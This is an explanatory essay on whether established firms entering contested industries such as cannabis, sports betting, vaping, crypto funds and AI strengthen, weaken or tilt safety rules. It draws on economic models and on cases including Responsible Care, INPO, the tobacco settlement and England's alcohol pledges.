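# How the entry of established firms changes safety rules in contested industries, and what this implies for AI

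## What a contested industry is and how to tell whether its safety rules got stronger

A contested industry is one whose legality, safety or moral standing is in open political dispute. Americans have argued over cannabis, sports betting, vaping and crypto-assets, and now argue about artificial intelligence (AI). Large companies from less contested industries often enter during the dispute, as when a brewer buys into cannabis or an asset manager offers a bitcoin fund. The contested industry's rules tend to change in the same years.

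There are three views of how the large companies change those rules. The first is that they strengthen protection for the public, because they have reputations to lose and because, as Basu and Dixit (2017) argue in *Too Small to Regulate*, a government can hold a few large corporations to a standard more easily than many small firms. The second is that they weaken protection, because they have the lobbyists and public standing to persuade governments to drop restrictions that smaller firms had to follow. The third is that they shape the rules to suit themselves, and accept or even request requirements that their smaller rivals cannot afford to meet. This is a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own.

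An industry can remain contested long after it is established. Reast, Lindgreen and colleagues, in *Legitimacy-seeking organizational strategies in controversial industries*, count alcohol, gambling and tobacco as controversial although all three are long established, and *Legitimation in contested industries* (2024) applies the term to mining and agricultural biotechnology. Many institutional theorists expect industries to settle down with time. Szyliowicz and Madsen (2016), in *Contested Environments*, asked why some do not. They tested five possible causes on the US marijuana industry and found that all five mattered: a wide variety of firms and practices, the regulations themselves, rival ideas of how the business should run, missing institutions, and clashing social beliefs. Regulations therefore help sustain the dispute as well as result from it, which complicates the study of rule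 changes.

### Who enters, and how

An established firm is a large company that won its reputation, customers and political access elsewhere before it entered the contested industry. A newcomer started in the contested industry and has no older business behind it. Chen, Williams and Agarwal (2012) make nearly the same distinction between "diversifying" entrants, which already existed in other industries, and "de novo" entrants, which were founded for the new one.

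Established firms enter in three ways. Some buy a stake in a newcomer, as the brewer Constellation Brands did in cannabis. Others launch their own product. The asset manager BlackRock, for example, applied to sell bitcoin through an exchange-traded fund, whose shares trade on a stock exchange. Roberts (2023), in *BlackRock files to launch Bitcoin ETF*, reported that its listed partners were Nasdaq and the crypto exchange Coinbase. Still others supply or sponsor the sellers by renting them computers, processing their payments or lending them a famous name.

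How a firm enters an industry affects what it wants from the safety rules. A company that launches a product usually has to obey the rules itself. They affect a shareholder only through the value of its shares, and a sponsor may collect its fee without being subject to most of them. *The birth of capabilities* (Helfat and Lieberman, 2002) found that gaps in a company's resources affect how quickly it enters a new industry and by what route.

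| Contested industry | Established firms | Entry | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto funds | BlackRock | June 2023 | US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) |
| Sports betting | MGM Resorts; Disney, through ESPN | 2018; 2023 | State gaming regulators |
| Cannabis | Constellation Brands; Altria | 2017; 2018 | Health Canada; US state agencies |
| Vaping | Lorillard; Altria | 2012; 2013 | US Food and Drug Administration |
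| AI | Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon | No single date | No single US agency; the AI Office in the European Union |

Even the clearest of these dates depends on what counts as entry. BlackRock's fund, the iShares Bitcoin Trust, filed its registration document, *Form S-1* (2023), with the SEC on 15 June 2023, but it could not sell shares to the public until the SEC agreed nearly seven months later.

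Cigarettes and data protection are also useful comparisons, although neither case involves an established firm entering the industry. Philip Morris already dominated the US cigarette market when Congress passed its tobacco law in 2009, and Google and Facebook were already very large when the European Union's data protection law took effect in 2018. These cases can show what happens under rules that favour large firms, but not the effect of entry.

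### Safety rules and market rules

A safety rule is a binding requirement meant to reduce harm to users or third parties. A market rule determines who may sell, such as a cap on the number of licences, a fee, or a stock exchange's listing standard. This follows a distinction economists have long made. Litan, in *Regulation*, calls limits on entry and price "economic" regulation, and rules about how a business operates, such as emission limits and compulsory disclosure, "social" regulation.

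Sorting rules by agency is too coarse for contested industries. Kenworthy (2025), in *Regulatory policy*, lists the SEC among the economic regulators and the Food and Drug Administration among the social ones, but the SEC applies a market rule when it permits a fund to trade and a safety rule when it makes the fund tell buyers how they could lose their money. The purpose of a single rule can also change. US bank regulators used to look closely at whether another bank was needed before they granted a charter. By Litan's account, they came to ask only whether the bank had enough capital and whether its owners were reputable. The charter is still a barrier to entry, but the grounds for refusing one are now much more about safety.

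So the news that a government has legalised something does not tell us which way its safety rules went. A state that opens a betting market and attaches age checks has relaxed a market rule and created a safety rule on the same day. (It has also given up a prohibition, which was a very demanding safety rule on paper and perhaps a feeble one on the street.)

### Strength

Researchers have often measured regulation by counting pages, and some now count words such as "shall" and "must". Radaelli and Rangoni (2025), in *Regulation and its Metrics*, point out that page counts can mislead because a single page can hold a strict prohibition. One of the better methods they compare is the "density-intensity" approach, which political scientists developed to track how policy grows and is dismantled. The approach measures how tight a requirement is (how much of a pollutant a plant may emit), its scope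 (how small a plant can be and still fall under the limit) and its "formal intensity", meaning whether an agency has the money, staff and procedures to apply the rule.

The strength of a safety rule depends on what it demands, how many firms and products it covers, and how well the regulator enforces it. These can change in opposite directions. If a legislature halves a permitted dose and also halves the number of inspectors, nobody can tell from the statute whether the rule got stronger. Reporting both changes is better than combining them into one score.

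Voluntary commitments, public promises by firms that no law enforces, have no strength in this sense, though they may well change what firms do. Binding rules can quickly replace such promises. Radaelli and Rangoni give the example of credit rating agencies, which in 2004 had only a non-binding international code. In 2009, after the financial crisis, the European Union replaced it with binding law, compulsory licensing and sanctions.

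### Tilt

A rule's tilt is the degree to which it burdens some competitors more than others, whatever its strength. In *Predation through Regulation*, Bartel and Thomas (1985) found two sources of tilt in US workplace and environmental regulation. A "compliance asymmetry" exists when a rule costs one firm more per unit of output than another, even if it is enforced evenly. An "enforcement asymmetry" exists when some firms face stricter enforcement or stricter rules, such as tighter standards for new plants than for old ones. Either can leave a regulated firm better off. If a costly rule drives small competitors out and prices rise, a large survivor may gain more from the higher price than it spends on compliance.

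A rule's tilt is separate from its strength, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a country's betting law requires only that websites display an age warning. The government replaces it with a licence for both websites and phone apps. Every operator must now check each customer's age, which costs $1 per customer. It must also pay for a yearly audit and a staffed help desk for problem gamblers, which together cost $2 million however many customers it has. The government also doubles the number of inspectors. The new rule requires more, covers more products and is better enforced, so it is stronger on all three counts.

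Suppose two operators each earn $100 per customer a year. The larger has 5 million customers, so it earns $500 million and pays $7 million, or 1.4 per cent of its revenue. The smaller has 50,000 customers, so it earns $5 million and pays $2.05 million, or 41 per cent, and probably closes.

The government could remove most of the tilt without weakening the protection by running the audits and the help desk itself and charging operators a levy per customer. It could instead exempt operators with fewer than 100,000 customers. That would keep the small firm in business, but its customers would lack the new protections, so coverage would fall. Firms may also stay small to keep an exemption. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Public Interest Comment on Laws and Regulations That Raise Barriers to Competition*, US public companies bunch around the market values at which heavier regulation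 begins. If the government only limited the country to three licences, it would tilt the market a great deal without strengthening any safety rule.

Real rules can combine the two in the same way. Litan describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency made power companies install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even where they burned low-sulphur coal. Coal producers in the eastern states had lobbied for this demanding requirement because their own coal was high in sulphur, and the scrubbers removed much of the reason to buy cleaner coal from the west.

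Tilt has to be checked for each rule, because a firm's size does not always show whether it will be hurt. In the scrubber case, the winners and losers were in different regions. Trebbi and co-authors used data on jobs in US workplaces to estimate that regulatory compliance costs the average firm 1.34 per cent of its wage bill. The share was highest in establishments of around 500 employees and lower in both smaller and larger ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), however, reviews studies which found that European data protection rules placed a heavier burden on smaller firms.

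### Why before and after is not enough

If a large firm enters an industry and the safety rules are stronger two years later, that is weak evidence that the firm helped strengthen them, because firms choose when to enter. A company with a reputation to protect will often wait until its lawyers expect legalisation, in which case it entered because of the expected rule change. A scandal can also cause both changes. If people fall ill from an untested product, the newcomers that sold it may lose their customers, which gives an established firm an opening, and the legislature may respond with stronger rules. Or an election may bring in new officials who would have rewritten the rules regardless of which firms were in the industry.

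*Unnatural Experiments?*, a paper on workers' compensation law in US states, argues that if states make policy in response to their own economic and political conditions, researchers may have to identify and control for the forces that led to a policy before they can measure its effects. The same forces make it hard to tell how the entry of established firms changed policy. For example, the SEC rejected more than 20 filings for Bitcoin funds before it approved several in January 2024, seven months after BlackRock applied, but in *Statement on the Approval of Spot Bitcoin Exchange-Traded Products*, the SEC's chair, Gensler, attributed the change to a court ruling against the agency.

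Looking at who gained from a rule does not solve the problem either. Bartel and Thomas went on to argue that large firms were using regulation as a weapon, but Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that the pattern of costs cannot establish this. Nearly every rule benefits someone, and a large firm's gain may be a by-product of something the public wanted anyway. They ask for evidence that the industry intended the change, that its actions plausibly helped cause it, and that the change went against the public interest. This standard is very hard to meet, and according to The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, there may be no case that meets it without controversy.

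Weaker evidence is still useful. Researchers can compare a firm's written requests with the final text of a rule, or compare states the firm entered with similar states it did not enter. A match between the request and the rule is stronger evidence of the firm's influence if the regulator had been planning something different.

### Why AI fits awkwardly

Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are established firms. OpenAI and Anthropic started without an older business behind them, but both are now large. Chen and colleagues noted that research had neglected what happens to the two kinds of entrant as they grow into incumbents. This matters a good deal in AI. An argument about the reputation a firm brings from an older business applies to Google but hardly to OpenAI, while an argument about the fixed cost of compliance applies to both.

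The three ways of entering also overlap in AI. Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell their own AI models, own stakes in OpenAI or Anthropic, and rent out the computers those companies depend on. There is also no clear period before established firms entered to use for comparison, since the technology companies were working on AI years before legislators began to write safety rules for it. The dispute over AI is mostly about safety and very little about whether selling it should be legal.

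### Where the three views part

Four disagreements do most of the work.

- Whether entry causes rules to change at all. Each of the three views assumes that it does. If established firms mostly arrive once they can see the rules coming, all three have the order of events wrong.

- Which rules large firms accept. Macedoni and Weinberger, who used machine learning to sort more than 20,000 US lobbying reports, found that a firm at the 75th percentile of sales was 12 percentage points likelier to support restrictive regulation than one at the 25th, holding capital constant. In their model large firms back rules with fixed costs and resist those whose cost rises with every sale. That would be bad news for safety in industries where the harm also rises with every sale. The reports come from the whole economy, however, and firms in a contested industry may want legal certainty enough to accept rules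 they would fight elsewhere.

- Whether entrants bring their old industry's rules with them. A brewer knows how to check ages and an asset manager knows how to look after other people's money, so regulators may get tested rules ready-made. They may also get the old industry's exemptions. Helfat and Lieberman found that firms tend to enter industries that call for resources they already have, which complicates the evidence: the rules may look familiar because the firm chose an industry where they already did.

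- Whether tilted rules still protect the public. In the betting example, everything depends on where the small operator's 50,000 customers go after it closes. If they move to the large licensed firm, they get the age checks and the help desk. If they move to an unlicensed site abroad, the stronger rule has left them with less protection than the old one gave.

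## The case that established firms bring stronger rules

An established firm that enters a contested industry can lose customers who already trust it. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when that threat is enough to keep a seller honest. The seller must charge enough above its costs that the profits it would lose if customers left exceed what it would gain by cheating.

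Suppose a firm could save $50 million by skipping a safety test, but its customers would leave for good when they found out. If an established firm makes a profit of $20 million a year and discounts future profits at 10 per cent a year, those profits are worth $200 million today, so it runs the test. A newcomer making $2 million a year has only $20 million at stake, so it skips the test. The established firm may also lose business elsewhere. When BlackRock offers a bitcoin fund, for example, it risks the trust of clients who own no bitcoin.

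A firm that behaves well may also want stronger rules for everyone, because firms in an industry often share a reputation. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that favourable opinion of the US chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990. Except for people living within a few miles of a plant, the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another. A careful company in that position is harmed by its careless rivals' accidents, so it has a reason to support rules that bind them.

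The argument depends on customers finding out about safety failures. It also depends on profit margins, because under Klein and Leffler's condition, a firm has no future profits to lose if competition drives prices down to cost.

### Liability and the size of the firm

Courts can also punish a careless firm, but only as far as it can pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed what happens when a firm cannot pay all the damages it owes.

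Suppose a product has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 billion of harm. The expected loss is $10 million, and a precaution costing $4 million would remove it, so the precaution is worth taking. A firm worth $50 million can lose no more than $50 million, so it expects to pay at most $0.5 million and skips the precaution. A firm worth $100 billion expects to pay the full $10 million and takes it. The threshold is $400 million, because a 1 per cent chance of losing that much equals the $4 million cost of the precaution. A successful newcomer could pass that threshold too, so the argument applies to any firm with enough assets, whether new or established.

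How much a firm must be worth before it takes a precaution depends on the type of liability. Under strict liability a firm pays for any harm it causes, while under negligence it pays only if it took too little care. Suppose the $4 million precaution only halves the risk but still saves more than it costs. Under strict liability, only firms worth more than $800 million would take it. Under negligence, a firm that takes it owes nothing, so the threshold stays at $400 million. This is why Shavell found that the problem is less severe under negligence.

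Governments have other ways to deal with firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause. They can make insurance compulsory, although an insured firm may become less careful if the insurer cannot observe its precautions. They can also require minimum assets. Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant whose expected losses are about $100,000 but which could do several million dollars of damage. A $2 million asset requirement would heavily favor wealthier firms, shutting out some operators who would gladly have paid the $100,000. Direct safety regulation avoids this problem because a firm must take the precaution before it may operate, but the regulator has to know which precautions to require.

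The large firm in the example might support such regulation. It already spends the $4 million that its small rival saves, so a law requiring the precaution would cost it nothing extra and would end the rival's advantage.

But the liability argument fails once the harm exceeds even the large firm's assets. If we multiply the small firm's figures by 2,000, the harm becomes $2 trillion, the precaution costs $8 billion, and the firm is worth $100 billion. The expected loss is $20 billion, but the firm expects to pay at most $1 billion, so it skips the precaution just as the small firm did. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

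The argument also does not apply to a company that enters by buying shares in a newcomer. Such a company usually risks only what it paid for the shares, so having a rich investor does little to make the newcomer more careful. The exception is when a court "pierces the corporate veil" and holds the shareholder liable.

### Complying with rules and advising on them

Large firms can also find it easier to comply. King and Lenox found that larger firms in the chemical industry cut their emissions faster, which gives this some support. Large firms can also tell a regulator things it does not know, but they profit from its decision.

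*Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Li, 2024), a paper for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference, models when a regulator should believe the firms it regulates. The regulator must decide whether to allow a new technology. One firm, the incumbent, dominates the existing market. It and several entrants have each developed a version of the new technology, and the firm with the best version would take the whole market. The firms know how good every version is, while the regulator knows only the odds. The regulator does not care which firm wins but suffers an extra loss if the winning version is bad enough to be harmful. Each firm can recommend a decision or stay silent, and the regulator cannot check what it says.

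An entrant earns nothing if the regulator refuses a new technology, so it recommends approval whenever its own version would win, even if that version is harmful. Its advice therefore gives the regulator no information about quality. The incumbent already has profits to protect, so it recommends approval only if it would win with something better than its current product. The regulator can trust the incumbent when it favours the technology. But the incumbent also opposes the technology when a rival has the better version, which is more likely when there is more competition.

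Suppose each firm has a 50% chance of developing a better product than the existing one, and the regulator fears harm so much that it approves new products only on the incumbent's advice.

| Firms with a version | Chance that at least one beats the existing product | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 37.5% |
| 10 | 99.9% | about 10% |

With one firm, the regulator always decides correctly, but with ten it usually refuses approval even though it almost always has a good product to approve. A regulator less afraid of harm will switch to approving by default once there are enough competitors. It then lets some harmful products through, although strong competition also makes a harmful winner less likely.

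The result assumes that firms can offer only unverifiable advice, so it does not cover products that a regulator can first test on a small scale. Callander and Li also set aside an outcome, possible with three or more firms, in which all the firms tell the truth because the regulator could spot a single liar. They argue that firms with nothing to gain would not bother to lobby.

The model's most important assumption for contested industries is that harm comes only from low quality. A firm's profit in the model equals the quality of its product, so a harmful product is always less profitable than the incumbent's existing one, and the incumbent never recommends it. Cigarettes are both profitable and harmful, so a tobacco company's advice on them could not be trusted in the same way.

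The model's incumbent also does not always match the established firms discussed here. The incumbent is credible because the new technology threatens its current sales. A brewer might be in that position if cannabis replaces beer, but a company whose older business is not threatened by the new product has the same reason as any entrant to recommend approval.

Regulators can also do harm by following an incumbent's advice. Callander and Li describe how RCA, the dominant radio company of the 1930s, told the US communications regulator that FM broadcasts would interfere with AM radio and television. The regulator restricted FM, which delayed its spread by well over a decade, and RCA captured much of the benefit when FM did spread.

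### One standard instead of many

A company that sells nationally may prefer one demanding rule to many different ones. If 50 states each required their own label and product test, at a cost of $2 million per state, a company selling in all of them would pay $100 million. It would gain from a single national rule that cost $30 million to meet, even if that rule were stricter than any of the state rules.

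The company here wants uniform rules, and it accepts strict ones only to get that uniformity. It would prefer a weak national rule costing $10 million. If that rule preempted, or displaced, the state rules, customers in the stricter states would lose protection. So the company's preference for uniformity leads to stronger rules only where the legislature refuses to offer the weaker rule.

### Responsible Care: a code without sanctions

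If a shared reputation were enough to discipline firms, an industry should be able to police itself without any law. Many have tried (alcohol companies, for example, have made voluntary pledges), and researchers have studied the chemical industry's attempt in unusual detail.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade body, created Responsible Care in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required members to have waste-reduction programmes but did not specify how large the reductions should be. Companies assessed their own progress, and at the time of King and Lenox's study the association had never expelled one for falling short.

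King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions data that factories must report to the US Environmental Protection Agency. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of product. Larger and better-known firms were more likely to join, as the reputation argument implies. Firms that polluted more than expected for their size and products were also more likely to join.

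Members then improved more slowly than non-members relative to their sectors, by about a tenth of the typical variation in yearly improvement. After 1990, the yearly rate at which non-members cut their total emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 2 points for members. When King and Lenox looked at changes within each firm, members' slower relative improvement was no longer statistically significant. They therefore warned against concluding that Responsible Care made members worse, though they found no sign that it had helped.

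One weakness of this comparison is that the firms chose whether to join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution*, tried to correct for that choice with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants. But membership appears to have reduced accidents over the same years, by an estimated 0.66 to 2.99 a year per 100 plants. Firms' concern for their reputation could explain the difference, since neighbours and newspapers notice an explosion much sooner than a slow rise in emissions.

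From 2005, the association required members to be certified by outside auditors. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) studied 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions (*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*). Li, Khanna and Vidovic found no significant effect on accidents either (*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*).

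### INPO: peer inspection with sanctions

Defenders of self-regulation can point to a more successful case. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, US electric utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's nuclear plants. GAO, Congress's auditor, reported in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) that INPO evaluated each plant about every 17 months against standards above the legal minimum. INPO had no legal authority, and its reports were confidential.

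INPO could still put heavy pressure on a poor performer. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the transformation of commercial nuclear power* describes a closed session at INPO's yearly conference in which chief executives see the plants ranked from best to worst. Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists numerical grades and insurance rates among the reasons INPO works. INPO also had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, which could close a plant. King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave the NRC its own assessment of a member, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

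The utilities also had unusually strong reasons to cooperate. An accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. Devanney, a blogger critical of the NRC, adds that the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on nuclear liability, had in effect made them one another's insurers. This partly solves Shavell's problem, because rivals that must help pay for harm exceeding a firm's assets have a reason to watch that firm.

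Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that every US utility with a nuclear plant now belongs to INPO and that the country has not had a nuclear accident since INPO was founded. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told him that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". But there are no non-member utilities to compare with, and the NRC regulated the same plants throughout. The evidence for INPO is therefore much less rigorous than the evidence against Responsible Care. It is also evidence for peer inspection on top of binding law. When a presidential commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling after the 2010 BP oil spill, its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, told Claims Journal (2010) that the body would be in addition to strong federal regulation.

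INPO's recent experience with newcomers fits the view that established firms accept more oversight. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors was in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers, whereas older manufacturers such as Westinghouse take part. The difference may also arise because INPO developed its methods around large conventional reactors and many of the start-ups are years from generating electricity. One start-up, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit before it knew how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors.

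A respected private inspector can also give a regulator grounds to do less. In 1982 the NRC cut back one type of special inspection because INPO was doing similar work. GAO later found about 12 cases in two years where the NRC decided against issuing a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. In 2026 Nieh defended a plan for fewer plant inspections by citing the industry's own safety culture. At the time, most of the companies in the reactor pilot had not yet joined INPO's programme.

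## The case that established firms bring weaker rules

A company that regulators trust can also ask them for looser rules. Many public-health researchers and political scientists expect it to do so when a rule would reduce the consumption it profits from. In their view, a brewer or tobacco company that enters a contested industry brings lobbyists, tax revenue and a respectable name, which make it harder for a government to restrict sales even if everyone acts in good faith.

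### Concentrated gains and diffuse losses

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that a few people with a lot at stake organise more easily than many people with a little at stake. When a group wins a political fight, members who did nothing benefit too, so each has a reason to leave the work to the others. That temptation grows with the size of the group.

Suppose that each year a safety rule would cost an industry $100 million and save 50 million people $4 each in medical bills, or $200 million in total. The rule is worth having, but hardly anyone will write to a legislator over $4. If the industry consists of 1,000 newcomers of equal size, each would lose $100,000 a year, and none of them would pay for a $5 million campaign against the rule. An established firm with a quarter of the market would lose $25 million a year. It could pay for the campaign itself and, if it won, recover the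 money within three months.

The rule costs the industry the same amount with or without the large firm, but the large firm has enough at stake to fight it alone. Newcomers can narrow this difference by pooling their money in a trade association. This argument holds only if the large firm opposes the rule. A firm that wanted stricter rules, for example to protect its reputation, could just as easily pay for a campaign in favour.

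### Lobbying as a subsidy

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) proposes that lobbying is mainly a subsidy to legislators. A legislator cares about many issues and has too few staff to work on them all, so a lobbyist who specialises in one issue can supply research, draft amendments and estimates of how colleagues will vote. This would help explain why lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which is odd if their job is to change minds. Buying votes does not explain much either. The paper cites an estimate that farm groups won votes on the 1985 US farm bill by raising their contributions by only $180.

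Suppose a legislator's office has 100 hours a week and spends 20 of them on loosening cannabis rules. If a lobbyist writes a speech that would have taken the staff 10 hours, the legislator may spend only 2 of the saved hours on cannabis and the other 8 on other issues. The lobbyist does better by offering help that the office can use only if it puts in its own time, which Hall and Deardorff compare to a matching grant. If the lobbyist adds an hour of work for every hour the staff spend on cannabis, and the legislator responds by moving 10 hours over from other issues, cannabis gets 60 hours of work instead of 20, even though the legislator's opinions haven't changed.

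An established firm usually has policy staff who know the legislature, while a newcomer may have none. The firm can also help a friendly legislator challenge a regulator's draft rule, which takes expertise that few legislative offices have.

But a subsidy only helps legislators who already share the firm's goals, so a firm with no allies gains little. Public-interest groups can subsidise their allies too. Hall and Deardorff expect this to work even for groups with no money or votes to offer, because legislators value their research. The theory predicts that a large firm's allies will work harder after it enters, but whether the rules get weaker depends on how much help legislators on the other side receive.

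### Governments that need the revenue

Taxes on a harmful product give a government a reason to want people to keep buying it. *Sin Taxes* (Haile, 2009) examines this conflict in the US tobacco settlement of 1998. The largest cigarette makers agreed to pay 46 states every year indefinitely, and the states dropped their claims for the cost of treating smokers. In 2008 the states received $8.2 billion from the settlement, on top of $15.6 billion in cigarette taxes.

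The payments fall when the companies ship fewer cigarettes. They can fall further if the companies also lose market share, so the states have a financial reason to protect those companies as well as cigarette sales in general. When Haile wrote, the states and the companies were in a dispute in which the states could have had to return up to $5.3 billion.

Several state attorneys general had said the money from the tobacco settlement should go to public health. Between 2000 and 2005, however, the states put 3.5 per cent of it into tobacco control and 22.9 per cent into filling budget gaps. *What States Preparing for Opioid Lawsuit Funds Can Learn from Tobacco Settlement* (St. Claire, Kintopf and colleagues, 2019) reports that less than 3 per cent was by then going towards tackling tobacco use.

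These figures show how the states spent the money, but not whether it made them more lenient towards smoking. Jayawardhana, Bradford and colleagues (2014), in *Master Settlement Agreement (MSA) Spending and Tobacco Control Efforts*, looked for such an effect in all 50 states and the District of Columbia, using four years between 1999 and 2006. Their index combines 41 measures of a state's efforts against tobacco. Higher payments went with lower scores, but there are three reasons for caution:

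- The estimate looks too large to take literally. A 10 per cent increase in payments, about $2.43 per resident, went with a drop of 0.76 in the index, which is most of a standard deviation.
- The link came from the part of the index that measures money and staff. The part that covers policies and programmes showed no significant link.
- Cause and effect may run the other way, as Jayawardhana and colleagues warn. A state that controls tobacco well will have fewer smokers and may receive less money as a result.

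Haile suggests that states could reduce the conflict of interest by selling their future payments to investors. If the conflict had been holding tobacco control back, states that sold their payments should have adopted stricter controls, but Jayawardhana and colleagues found no detectable difference.

A tax also discourages people from buying the product. Haile cites estimates that a 10 per cent rise in price cuts cigarette consumption by 3 to 6 per cent. The average price of a premium pack rose by a third after the settlement, from $2.29 to $3.05, which on those estimates would cut consumption by 10 to 20 per cent. A state can therefore depend on tobacco money and reduce smoking at the same time. Dependence is more likely to stop the state from doing more to reduce smoking, such as paying for programmes that help people quit.

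States that tax sports betting face a similar temptation. But a dollar of tax is worth the same to a state whether it comes from a newcomer or a casino company, so established firms add to the temptation only if they make the industry larger.

### Respectability and voluntary commitments

Governments find it awkward to impose tight limits on companies they have presented as partners. *Alcohol free?*, a study of UK and Scottish obesity policies, cites England's 2004 public health strategy, which quoted the head of the Portman Group, mostly funded by the alcohol industry, on the group's "strong shared agenda with government in promoting responsible drinking". The Scottish Government also had a formal partnership with the industry, but Scotland still legislated for a minimum price per unit of alcohol in 2012, so such partnerships do not rule out strict laws.

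Companies can also offer voluntary commitments in the hope of avoiding a law, and AI companies have made many. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested this strategy in experiments on US voters, environmental activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter environmental regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part, which four large firms can arrange more easily than a thousand small ones. The experiments measured what people wanted, though, and a legislature may act differently.

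A voluntary programme that displaces a law does not always harm the public. In the model in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delays. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* adds that the public benefits only if the firms are sincere, and that even then a law might have achieved more.

### England's alcohol pledges

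The UK government launched the Public Health Responsibility Deal for England in March 2011. Companies and other organisations signed pledges on food, alcohol, physical activity and health at work. The health secretary, Andrew Lansley, said that partnership could achieve "more progress, more quickly, with less cost than legislation", according to *Comparative institutional analysis for public health*. One alcohol pledge, which the Institute of Alcohol Studies' *Dead on Arrival?* reproduces, was to remove a billion units of alcohol a year from the market by December 2015. (A British unit is 10 millilitres of pure alcohol.)

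Six health bodies, including the British Medical Association and the Royal College of Physicians, took part in the early discussions but refused to sign. *Public-private partnerships and the politics of alcohol policy in England* (Hawkins and McCambridge, 2019) reports that the health bodies objected to the industry's conflicts of interest, the weakness of the proposed measures and the lack of clarity about what would happen if companies broke their promises.

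Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2015), in *The Public Health Responsibility Deal*, asked how much of what companies promised was new. They studied four alcohol pledges, covering labelling, under-age sales, advertising and the alcohol content of drinks. Each signatory had to publish a plan and report on its progress every spring. Two researchers coded each plan separately, and a third settled disagreements. A plan got a 1 if everything in it seemed to result from the Responsibility Deal, a 2 if some of it might have, and a 3 if the company was already doing it or would have done it anyway. Codes 4 and 5 were for plans that were too vague or missing. For instance, a plan that said the company's labels had met the standard since 2007 would get a 3.

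The plans listed 432 actions. Knai and colleagues judged that the deal had probably prompted 49 of them (11 per cent) and possibly another 104 (24 per cent). The remaining 279 (65 per cent) had already happened or were under way. In 2007, four years before the deal began, many companies had agreed to put health information on their labels. The shares were much higher for the pledge to cut alcohol content, where the deal had probably prompted 36 per cent of the commitments and possibly another 43 per cent.

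The researchers then read the progress reports for the 93 plans with a code of 1 or 2. In 2013, 92 per cent of these signatories sent a report, but only 44 per cent of the reports contained figures that showed progress. In 2014, 75 per cent sent one, and one report in seven repeated the previous year's text word for word. Companies that had promised to cut alcohol content reported launching or promoting weaker drinks more often than reducing the alcohol in existing ones. But a new weaker drink reduces how much alcohol people consume only if they choose it instead of a stronger one.

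The codes are the researchers' judgements of what companies wrote about themselves. The researchers took the plans at face value, which probably made the deal look more effective than it was. On the other hand, they did not weight actions by size, so a change by a national supermarket chain counted no more than one by a small firm. The study had no comparison group and did not measure drinking or health.

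The case also cannot show that the pledges replaced a law. Hawkins and McCambridge point out that the government rejected minimum unit pricing in the same period, but it might have done so without the deal. Documents showing that ministers dropped planned legislation because of the pledges would be better evidence. The alcohol companies also had not recently entered a contested industry, so although the case shows that voluntary commitments can add little, it does not show what happens when an established firm enters one.

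### Lifting a ban and weakening a rule

Legalisation can bring new safety rules, although people who argue that established firms weaken rules often count it as an example of weakening. A firm that wants licences and laboratory tests to replace a ban on cannabis does not necessarily want to drop the tests five years later.

Legalisation could still lead to weaker rules. Once sales are legal, the industry pays taxes, hires lobbyists and gains respectable partners, all of which can make later restrictions harder to pass. Someone who expects this may reasonably oppose legalisation even if its first rules are good.

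The usual reply is that legal supply can be safer than an illegal market even under light rules. A legal seller has a known address and a brand that would suffer if its product poisoned people. Whether legalisation reduces total harm depends on how much safer the legal product is and how many more people use it. Suppose the illegal product seriously injures 10 in every 10,000 users a year and the lightly regulated one injures 4. If the legal product fully replaces the illegal one, total injuries fall unless the number of users rises to at least 2.5 times its earlier level.

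| Situation | Legal users | Illegal users | Serious injuries a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Light rules, some growth in use | 1,500,000 | 200,000 | 800 |
| Light rules, rapid growth in use | 3,000,000 | 200,000 | 1,400 |

With 200,000 people still buying illegally, legalisation reduces injuries as long as there are fewer than 2 million legal users. An established firm may have better quality control, which would reduce injuries, but also better advertising, which could increase them by attracting more users. The argument for legalisation is weaker where the harm comes from normal use of the product, as with cigarettes, because a legal cigarette is hardly safer than a smuggled one.

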